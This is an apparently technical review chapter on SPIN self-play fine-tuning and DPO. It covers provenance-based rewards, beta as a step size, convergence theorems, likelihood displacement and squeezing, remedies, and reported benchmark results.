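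2. Sample a response to each prompt from the current policy, $\pi_t$.
3. Pair each dataset response, as chosen, with the sampled one, as rejected.
4. Freeze a copy of $\pi_t$ as the reference policy and minimise the loss, starting from $\pi_t$.
5. Call the result $\pi_{t+1}$ and return to step 2.

*NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes NVIDIA's training toolkit, which implements SPIN in this way. The toolkit reuses the DPO loss function and copies the trained weights into the reference policy at the end of each round. Training takes most of the computing time. With 50,000 prompts and eight A100 processors, Chen and colleagues needed 1.45 hours to sample the responses and 4.32 hours to train on them for two epochs.

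SPIN resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data, but SPIN uses versions of the same language model for both roles.

### Provenance labels fit the logistic model exactly

SPIN labels responses by their source, which is a weaker guide to quality than human judgement. The mathematics is better justified, though, because the Bradley–Terry model describes these labels exactly and only approximates how people choose.

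To see this, suppose someone shuffles a SPIN pair and shows us the two responses, $a$ and $b$. One came from the dataset and the other from $\pi_t$. Leaving out the prompt to save space, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $a$ is the dataset response:

$$P(a \text{ from dataset}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)\,\pi_t(b)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)\,\pi_t(b) + \pi_{\text{data}}(b)\,\pi_t(a)}$$

$$= \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)}{\pi_t(a)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(b)}{\pi_t(b)}\right)$$

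The second line is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the prompt. For example, if $a$ is three times as likely under the dataset's distribution as under $\pi_t$, and $b$ is equally likely under both, the reward gap is $\log 3 = 1.10$ and $a$ is the dataset response with a probability of 75%.

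Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a counterpart for single responses in *SPACE*. If a response is equally likely to be drawn from the dataset or from $\pi_t$, the probability that it came from the dataset is $\sigma(\log \pi_{\text{data}} - \log \pi_t)$. The constant disappears because there is no second response to compare with.

This reward reflects every difference between the two sources, however trivial. Suppose 20% of dataset responses begin with "Certainly" and 5% of the policy's responses do. Starting with that word then adds $\log 4 = 1.39$ to a response's reward. A difference in accuracy affects the reward no more than a difference in phrasing that separates the sources equally well.

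Two examples from Chen and colleagues show a benefit and a drawback of this. One prompt gives two addresses in Bonn and asks whether they are the same place. The supervised model wrongly answers yes. The dataset response is correct, and so is the policy's answer after two rounds. Another prompt asks how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The dataset response explains that it has no access to current data and suggests asking the local government. After three rounds, the policy's answer opens with a similar disclaimer, then gives growth forecasts of 2.3% and 2.8% and attributes them to a report by the consultancy PwC. The policy has learned to imitate the style of the dataset response without its caution, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether the figures are real.

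### Beta as a step size

With human labels, the scale of the reward is unknown, because noisy raters and a weak KL penalty can produce the same data. Labelling responses by their source removes this ambiguity. The reward is then the log-ratio of the two distributions that produced the responses, and it is measured in nats, like the log-ratio that beta multiplies.

At the minimum of the loss, the implicit reward equals the true reward apart from the constant:

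$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Solving for the new policy gives the result that Chen and colleagues call Theorem 5.4:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The theorem requires the logistic loss, a network that can represent the resulting policy, and training that finds the global minimum.

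With beta at 1, $\pi_t$ cancels and the new policy is the target distribution itself. One round would be enough, and further rounds would change nothing. For other values, it helps to take logarithms:

$$\log \pi_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)\log \pi_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_{\text{data}} + \text{constant}$$

Apart from the constant, a beta of 1 moves the log-probabilities exactly to the target, and a beta of 5 moves them a fifth of the way. A beta below 1 moves them past the target, so the new policy exaggerates the differences between the dataset and the old policy. At 0.1, the usual DPO default, they move ten times as far as they should. With human labels, no value of beta matches a target distribution in this way, because preference data do not specify one.

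The cancellation depends on drawing the rejected responses from the same policy that serves as the reference, so it fails if a developer keeps the first model as the reference throughout. Chen and colleagues also depart from it slightly in their own experiments. From the second round on, they add the previous round's samples to the new ones, so half the rejected responses come from $\pi_{t-1}$ while the reference is $\pi_t$. The derivation then gives

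$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\pi_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_{t-1}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Even with beta at 1, training on rejected responses from the previous policy misses the target unless the last two policies are the same. If $\pi_t$ has already reached the target, training on the old samples moves it away. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) describes a variant that also trains on older samples but uses the policy that produced each batch as the reference for that batch. The ideal policy for every batch is then the target if beta is 1, but differs between batches at any other beta.

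### When does training stop?

Theorem 5.2, the other main result of Chen and colleagues, concerns the point at which SPIN has nothing left to learn. It assumes that the network can represent the target distribution, and it covers any convex, decreasing loss whose slope at zero is negative. It has two parts:

- If $\pi_t$ already equals the target, leaving it unchanged minimises the loss, whatever the value of beta.
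- If $\pi_t$ differs from the target, there is some beta for which leaving it unchanged does not minimise the loss.

The first part follows from symmetry. When both responses come from the same distribution, margins of $m$ and $-m$ are equally common. A convex loss averaged over $m$ and $-m$ is never lower than its value at zero, and the unchanged policy gives every pair a margin of zero.

For the second part, the proof compares the unchanged policy with the target itself. As beta increases from zero, the target's loss starts level with that of the unchanged policy and falls at a rate proportional to

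$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{data}})$$

This sum is positive whenever the distributions differ, so for a small enough beta the target has a lower loss than the unchanged policy.

Chen and colleagues conclude that SPIN's optimisation stops at the target and only there. This doesn't guarantee that SPIN will reach the target, because a fixed point can be unstable. They also write that Theorem 5.4 confirms convergence to the target, but this is true only for some values of beta.

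The theorem is also weaker for some losses. With $\ell(z) = -z$, the average margin at the target is zero for every policy, so every policy is a minimum, including the unchanged one. The logistic loss is strictly convex, so the unchanged policy is the only minimum for any positive beta.

Wang and colleagues argue that SPIN becomes unstable as the policy improves, because its objective turns into a constant that any policy minimises. This holds for pairs of identical responses, whose margin is always zero, but two equal distributions can still produce different responses. If both sources give response A with a probability of 60% and response B otherwise, 48% of pairs contain one of each, and the average logistic loss on those pairs rises if the policy shifts towards either response. Limited data is a more likely cause of the instability, because the labels are almost random when the policy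 is near the target, and a large network can memorise them.

### A two-response example

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The first policy gives each a probability of 50%, and the dataset's distribution gives A 60% and B 40%. The policy's log-odds of A over B start at 0, and the target is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$.

Let $e_t$ be the policy's log-odds minus the target's. Theorem 5.4 implies that

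$$e_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)e_t$$

The error shrinks from round to round only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires a beta above 0.5. The same multiplier applies to any pair of responses, so the condition doesn't depend on there being only two. Starting from 50%, the probability of A would develop as follows:

| Beta | Error multiplied by | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
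|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 69% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.1 | −9 | 98% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

With a beta of 5, the policy approaches the target slowly from one side. At 0.75 it overshoots but settles, at 0.5 it alternates forever, and at 0.1 it swings further each time.

The policy overshoots because the loss multiplies the log-ratio gap by beta before converting it to a preference probability. In the first round, when a pair contains both responses, A is the dataset response 60% of the time. To predict 60% with beta at 0.1, the policy needs a log-ratio gap of 4.05 nats, ten times the 0.405 nats that separate it from the target. Training widens the gap until the prediction is right, and by then the policy gives A a probability of 98%.

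The problem would not show up in the loss values. With exact training, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.683 in the first round at every beta in the table. Chen and colleagues prove that the lowest possible loss depends only on how different the two sources are, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so beta affects only which policy attains that loss.

### Why real training does not swing like this

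The table shows an idealised consequence of Theorem 5.4 that nobody has observed in a language model. Chen and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 in their first three rounds. Exact training at that beta would multiply the error by −9 each round, but their benchmark scores rose steadily, so their training must have stopped far short of the exact solution.

Stopping early can prevent the overshoot. In the example, exact training with beta at 0.1 moves the log-odds by 4.05. If training covers only a tenth of that distance, it ends at the target of 0.405. The step therefore depends on how far training gets in a round as well as on 1/beta. Chen and colleagues kept the steps small, with a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ in the first two rounds and $10^{-7}$ in the last two. Shen and colleagues also used a beta of 0.1, with a similar learning rate and a single epoch, and their model improved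 too. But they ran only one round, so they could not have seen a swing between rounds.

Long responses make the exact solution even harder to reach. Imagine that each source's text is, on average, 0.1 nats per token more likely under its own distribution than under the other. For responses of 300 tokens, the reward gap averages 60 nats, so the labels are practically certain. The consequences depend on beta:

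| Beta | Gap at which a pair's weight falls to 0.1 | Gap that matches the target | Gap at the exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 nats | 60 nats | 600 nats |
| 1 | 2.2 nats | 60 nats | 60 nats |
| 5 | 0.44 nats | 60 nats | 12 nats |

With beta at 1, the minimum of the loss is exactly the target, but the gradient almost vanishes long before the policy gets there. A beta of 0.1 puts the minimum in the wrong place, but may still bring the policy closer to the target in practice. Having the correct minimum is therefore not enough by itself to justify training with a beta of 1.

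The theorem also assumes unlimited data. In a real dataset, each pair of responses typically has only one label, so the preference looks certain and the loss has no finite minimum. Training that ran long enough would therefore not converge to the policy in Theorem 5.4.

Chen and colleagues raised beta to 5 in their fourth and last round. They reason that a larger beta changes the policy less, which keeps training stable near the target. The theorem supports this, and so does the gradient, since a pair loses most of its weight once the margin between its two responses has grown by half a nat. But a large beta holds the policy roughly where it is whether or not it has reached the target.

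### SPIN as adversarial imitation

Imitation learning trains a learner to copy an expert from examples, without knowing the expert's reward. SFT does this directly, an approach called behavioural cloning. Adversarial imitation learning instead trains a reward function to separate the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and trains the learner to earn that reward. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation learning, with a reward function built from the policy and its previous version.

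Their general objective is

$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[g\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]\big) - \psi(r)\Big]$$

The link function $g$ transforms the difference in average reward, and $\psi$ penalises or rules out some reward functions. The game minimises a distance between the policy and the dataset, and $g$ and $\psi$ together determine which distance.

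With a linear link and rewards limited to the range from $-R$ to $R$, the best reward function gives $R$ to every response that is more common in the dataset than under the policy and $-R$ to every response that is less common. The difference in average reward is then $2R$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of responses. In the two-response example, the distance at the start is 0.1, so the average rewards differ by $0.2R$.

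The logistic link gives ordinary SPIN, which Li and colleagues describe as minimising a KL divergence. Their proof starts from Theorem 5.4 and shows that, for a beta of at least 1,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

With beta at 5, each exact round removes at least a fifth of the divergence. In the two-response example, the first round removes about a third, reducing it from 0.020 to 0.013 nats. The proof doesn't cover a beta below 1, so it doesn't apply to the 0.1 that Chen and colleagues mostly used.

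Li and colleagues mainly criticise SPIN for placing no limit on the size of its reward. If a dataset response is 40 nats less likely under the policy than under the dataset's distribution, the reward is 40 plus the constant. In their experiments, SPIN's gradient norm started near $10^4$ and soon collapsed to about $10^{-4}$, which they regard as a sign of unstable training. The norm would also collapse if the margins quickly became so large that the pairs had almost no weight in the gradient. Li and colleagues propose a loss that keeps the reward within fixed limits.

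They also prove a convergence theorem for a general version of the game. It concerns the duality gap, which measures how much the two players could gain in total by changing strategy while the other stood still. After $K$ rounds, this gap is at most proportional to

$$\frac{(D + B)\,R^2}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $R$ limits the size of the reward, and $D$ and $B$ measure how far the policies and reward functions can be from the correct ones. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

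The theorem leaves out much of what happens in practice:

- It assumes a linear link and a bounded reward, whereas SPIN uses a logistic link and an unbounded reward.
- It assumes that the true reward and the target policy are among those the network can represent, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may be false for language models.
- It limits how fast the reward function changes between rounds and makes beta grow with the square root of the number of rounds. SPIN does neither.
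- It applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, while developers use the last one.

The average policy can differ greatly from the last one. With beta at 0.5 in the two-response example, the policy alternates between 69% and 50% for ever. The average is 59.6%, very near the target of 60%, although no single policy comes close. Li and colleagues note that a guarantee for the last policy would need stronger assumptions.

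### The ceiling set by the dataset

If SPIN works perfectly, the final policy's responses have the same distribution as those in the dataset, including the same rate of each mistake. SFT has the same ideal endpoint, so any advantage of SPIN over SFT must come from how training behaves with limited data and imperfect optimisation.

Li and colleagues conclude that self-play of this kind cannot improve a model without limit. When they ran their own variant for six rounds on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the average score on four benchmarks levelled off after the third round. This is consistent with a ceiling, but scores can level off for other reasons, such as fading gradients, so it doesn't show that the model had matched the dataset.

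RLHF has no such fixed endpoint. Zeng and colleagues attribute part of its advantage over SFT to the reward model, which can guide the policy to good responses that are not in the SFT data. SPIN also samples new responses, but it always marks them as rejected. If the policy finds an excellent answer that the dataset's writers would rarely have given, exact training makes that answer less likely.

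In the two-response example, suppose B is the better answer. The first policy gives B 50% of the time and the dataset gives it 40% of the time, so SPIN lowers the policy's probability of B towards 40%. When B comes from the policy and A from the dataset, SPIN labels B as rejected, but a judge who preferred B would have labelled it as chosen.

Li and colleagues write that for a considerable share of prompts the dataset response may be no better than the policy's, or partly worse. They describe the training signal in such cases as ambiguous or misspecified. This is true if the aim is quality, but if the aim is to imitate the dataset, the label is still correct because the preferred response did come from it, and the mathematics of SPIN works equally well whether the dataset is good or bad.

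The problem is likely to grow as starting models improve. UltraChat, the dataset in the original SPIN experiments, dates from 2023. Li and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 models from 2025, whose own answers may often be better than the ones they learn to copy. A developer could remove the pairs in which a judge prefers the sampled response, but the remaining labels would depend on quality as well as source, and the exact formula for the reward would no longer hold. Chen and colleagues suggest using a target distribution that changes during training to get past the ceiling, but leave this to future work.

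## Why can the probability of the chosen response fall during training?

The DPO loss depends on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-ratio falls further. This happens often, and whether it is harmful depends on which other responses gain the lost probability.

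### A growing margin with falling probabilities

In the worked pair, the chosen response starts at −60 nats and the rejected one at −50. Here are three ways in which training could change them:

| Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Log-ratio gap | Loss with beta at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 |
| −4 | −9 | 5 | 0.474 |
| +9 | +4 | 5 | 0.474 |

In the middle row, the chosen response has become about 55 times less likely, yet the loss is the same. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can approach zero through lowering the rejected response's probability alone. Because the gap is measured in log probabilities, this is easy when both responses are already likely. Raising the chosen response's probability from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.69 nats to the gap, while lowering the rejected response's from 0.5 to 0.001 adds 6.2.

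All probabilities add up to 1, so other responses must gain what the chosen and rejected responses lose. Suppose a model answers a question with "No" 60% of the time, "Never" 30% and "Yes" 10%, and the training pair prefers "No" to "Never". If these probabilities change to 30%, 5% and 65%, the log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 1.10 nats and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.640, even though the model now usually answers "Yes".

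One common set-up even makes a fall likely. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses before DPO. If this worked perfectly, the chosen responses would look like samples from the reference policy, and their average log-ratio would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

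If fine-tuning made the reference policy match the distribution of chosen responses exactly, any change to the policy would make those responses less likely on average. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts this argument and its conclusion that DPO inevitably lowers their likelihood. "Inevitably" is too strong, because fine-tuning never matches the two distributions exactly, and in some experiments the chosen responses become more likely.

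### Overlapping gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out when a single training step lowers the chosen response. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For a small step,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

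where $C$ is the learning rate times beta times the pair's weight. The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when the same parameter changes affect both responses. Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen gradient and 9 for the rejected one. With a dot product of 3, the chosen response rises by $C$ and the rejected one falls by $6C$. With a dot product of 5, they fall by $C$ and $4C$. If the chosen gradient is the longer one, both responses can rise instead, which is a problem when the aim is to stop the model from producing the rejected text. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer.

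Beta and the reference policy affect only $C$, which is always positive, so in one small step on one pair, neither can change whether the probability of the chosen response rises or falls.

The gradients overlap most when the responses are alike. Pal and colleagues studied pairs that differ in a single token, such as "The answer is 12 apples in total" and "The answer is 15 apples in total". The tokens before the number have the same context in both responses, so their gradients cancel. At the number, training raises the probability of "12" and lowers that of "15". It pushes the tokens after the number up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, where the context is nearly identical. According to Ren and Sutherland (2024) in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Pal and colleagues show that these later tokens become less likely in the chosen response.

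The size of the push on a token is roughly 1 minus its probability, which may explain why the probability of the chosen response can fall. If the model gives "apples" a probability of 95% after "12" and 90% after "15", the upward push after "12" is 0.05 and the downward push after "15" is 0.10, so the net push on "apples" is downward.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the fall likelihood displacement and reduced it to a very small experiment. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned three models to answer with the chosen token, and then ran DPO on one prompt with one-token responses. The table gives the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts:

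| Model | Training pair | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, with and without a leading space |

Earlier researchers had attributed the fall to limited model capacity, large datasets, long responses or the SFT stage. The experiment showed that none of these is necessary, since the probability also fell when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on a single pair of one-token responses, and models without the SFT stage behaved similarly.

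Razin and colleagues attribute the fall to the geometry of the last layer. A language model turns the context into a vector, called the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the dot product of this vector with the token's own vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Anything the two tokens share, such as negation, cancels in the subtraction. Suppose the chosen token "No" is (1, 1), the rejected token "Never" is (1, −1), and "Yes" is (−1, 2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), and adding it to the hidden embedding raises the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Yes" by 4, so "No" can lose probability to "Yes". Training also changes the token vectors, which raises the chosen token's score, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

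For longer responses, they derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of each response,

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition for a fall in the chosen response's probability, but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients. To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by score and trained separate models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in sets with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall, so Pal and colleagues' explanation seems to cover a special case.

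The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generate two responses to a set of unsafe prompts, and a judge model marked refusals as better. The training was meant only to increase refusals, but the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs compared two similar texts, much like "No" and "Never".

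### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland start from the push on the rejected response. They prove, for a simple classifier, that lowering one token's probability always raises the most likely of the other tokens. The remaining tokens may lose probability too, especially if the rejected token was already unlikely. The table applies their formula to four tokens, using a large step of the same size in both cases:

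| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 87% | 48% |
| B | 20% | 9% | 37% |
| C | 9% | 3% | 13% |
| D | 1% | 0.04% | 1.3% |

Pushing down the unlikely token D frees almost no probability, yet B and C lose more than half of theirs to A. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down the likely token A instead spreads its probability over the other tokens.

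They tested for this effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs whose responses came from other sources. During DPO, the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both and unrelated sentences all eventually became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 nats within eight epochs. A model with such concentrated probabilities is more likely to repeat phrases. The probability of the other responses fell more steeply after longer SFT.

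Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the full explanation. They prove that the chosen token never loses probability in the simple classifier, because the upward push on it cancels the squeezing. Ren and Sutherland accept this when the upward and downward pushes act in the same context, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts differ, as they do in real responses after the first token where the chosen and rejected responses differ. The two explanations are compatible, and neither group has measured how much each contributes in ordinary training.

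Later work confirms that the probability falls, but the cause is less settled. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds the fall on test data as well as training data, and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes squeezing in models that process images, mainly when the rejected response is easy to recognise as bad. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual responses over four epochs. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in every later one, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO, the method the paper proposes. SquaredPO in effect raises beta for a chosen response as its probability drops, which pulls that probability back towards its value under the reference policy.

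### What self-generated rejected responses change

Squeezing should be weaker when the model wrote the rejected response, because sampling mostly picks likely tokens. Squeezing acts on individual tokens, which can be likely even when the whole response is improbable. For example, a 300-token response with a log-probability of −100 nats has an average token probability of about 72%. Ren and Sutherland count SPIN and on-policy DPO among the methods that reduce squeezing in this way, though they did not measure the reduction.

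In SPIN, the chosen text comes from the dataset and is often less likely under the model than the rejected text. Unlikely tokens tend to have longer gradients, so by the gradient condition both responses might rise together more often than they fall together. The derivation of SPIN also gives an exact prediction for the average. If $\pi_t$ is the previous policy, the average log-ratio of fresh dataset responses is

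$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Chosen responses therefore become more likely on average exactly when the policy gets closer to the dataset by this measure. In the earlier two-response example, exact training with beta at 1 raises their average log-probability by 0.02 nats. With beta at 0.1, the policy overshoots and the average falls by 0.95 nats. In SPIN, a falling average on held-out dataset responses is therefore a sign that the policy is moving away from its target.

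When both responses come from the current model and a judge ranks every pair, the average of the two log-ratios is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. If the average gap is 5 nats and this divergence is 1 nat, the chosen responses rise by 1.5 nats and the rejected ones fall by 3.5. If the divergence is 4 nats, they fall by 1.5 and 6.5. The predictions for each combination are:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Squeezing at the start | Chosen responses on average |
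|---|---|---|---|
| Another source | Another source | Strong | Often fall |
| Dataset | Current model (SPIN) | Weak | Rise if the policy gets closer to the dataset |
| Current model | Current model | Weak | Rise if the divergence is less than half the gap |
| Current model | Another source | Strong | Uncertain, since squeezing may favour them |

The protection against squeezing can wear off within a round, because training makes the rejected responses unlikely. A higher beta limits this, because the gradient from each pair loses most of its initial strength at a smaller gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios. Fresh samples in the next round restore the protection.

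Training on self-generated text does not prevent the displacement caused by similar chosen and rejected responses. The refusal experiment used the models' own responses, and refusals still dropped sharply. When Razin and colleagues instead used responses from a varied set of other models, the chosen responses became more likely and refusals did not drop. That comparison changed both responses in each pair, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected one. Displacement is probably a bigger problem in SPIN's later rounds, as the model's responses come to resemble the dataset's.

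In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that methods that sample on-policy or push down the probability of some responses generally beat offline and maximum-likelihood methods. Pan and colleagues found that once the two responses differ enough, making the rejected one worse helps little, and that the quality of the chosen response matters more. Rejected responses sampled on-policy therefore seem useful, but a developer still has to check that the responses in each pair differ enough.

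### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy adds an SFT term for the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

with $\alpha$ at 1 and beta at 0.1. For a 200-token response, the DPO term initially pushes the chosen log-probability up with a coefficient of 0.05, and the added term contributes 0.005. The added term never fades, and it matches the DPO term once the margin reaches 2.9.

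Pang and colleagues sampled solutions to school mathematics problems from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. After one round, the model solved 73.1% of the GSM8K test problems with the added term and 61.8% without it, up from 55.6% before training. The chosen responses became less likely without the term and more likely with it. Running SFT on the chosen responses before plain DPO gave only 60.3%, and the probability of those responses fell more steeply, which is consistent with the KL argument.

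The term does not always help. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), adding the term made iterative DPO perform worse, even though the chosen responses were more likely with it. At step 200 of the third round, the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses were −126 and −222 with the term, and −166 and −350 without it. The paper suggests that the term made the model's distribution collapse. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also finds that raising the likelihood of better responses does not reliably improve win rates.

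This remedy may suit SPIN better. Without the division by length, the added term is ordinary SFT on the dataset, so it has the same ideal endpoint as SPIN when beta is 1. At other betas, the term pulls the endpoint towards the dataset. By contrast, when the chosen responses are the model's own, the term reinforces text that the model already produces.

Pal and colleagues' method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference policy:

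$$m = \beta\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \lambda \max(0,\, -h_\theta(y_w))\big)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio. If the log-probability of the chosen response in the worked pair falls by 4 nats and that of the rejected one by 9, a $\lambda$ of 50 changes the margin from 0.5 to −19.5 and the loss from 0.47 to 19.5. Training then concentrates on restoring the chosen response's probability, even if its label is wrong. In self-play, the penalty also depends on which reference policy is used. If the reference is updated each round, any lower probability left at the end of one round becomes the baseline for the next, so small falls could add up.

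Filtering removes pairs with similar responses before training. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. If each pair has to be sampled and judged, discarding at least 85% of them wastes most of that work. They also did not test whether filtering helps general instruction following.

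Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. This made the model slightly worse at first, with a 47% win rate against the usual procedure. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% by Claude. This step is less necessary in SPIN because the rejected responses are already likely.

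Removing the downward push on rejected responses altogether would be a mistake. Pang and colleagues found that SFT on correct solutions also made incorrect ones more likely, and reached only 65.2% accuracy. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this push may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

### When a fall is harmless

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. For example, Llama-3-8B shifted probability from "Yes" to "yes", which is an equally good answer. Most chat prompts have many good answers, so a model can become less likely to produce one particular response and still answer well. In *AIPO* (2024), a model trained with a DPO variant improved over repeated rounds while the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell.

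A fall in the chosen response's probability is more likely to be harmful in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to the drops in mathematics and reasoning performance that several groups have seen after DPO, since only a few responses to such prompts are correct. Even there, the probability of one written solution can fall harmlessly if other correct solutions become more likely. A developer can't distinguish these cases from the log-probabilities of the training pair, and so has to sample new responses and check them.

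## How well has training against an earlier policy worked?

SPIN raised benchmark scores in its first test, on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. In later tests on other models it did about as well as ordinary SFT, and in some repeat runs its scores fell after the third round. Three proposed fixes, T-SPIN, SPACE and SPIF, beat SPIN in their developers' own tests, but some of their leads are no larger than the differences between repeated runs of SPIN.

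### The original experiment

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a Mistral model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on the 200,000 dialogues of UltraChat200k. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues and trained for two epochs in each of four rounds. The main score was the average over six tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Five are multiple-choice, and the sixth, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems.

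| Round | Pairs | Learning rate | Beta | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SPIN | | | | 58.14 | |
| 1 | 50,000 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | 60.80 | +2.66 |
| 2 | 100,000 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | 62.12 | +1.32 |
| 3 | 100,000 | $10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | 62.97 | +0.85 |
| 4 | 100,000 | $10^{-7}$ | 5 | 63.16 | +0.19 |

The number of pairs doubles after the first round because half the rejected responses then come from the round before.

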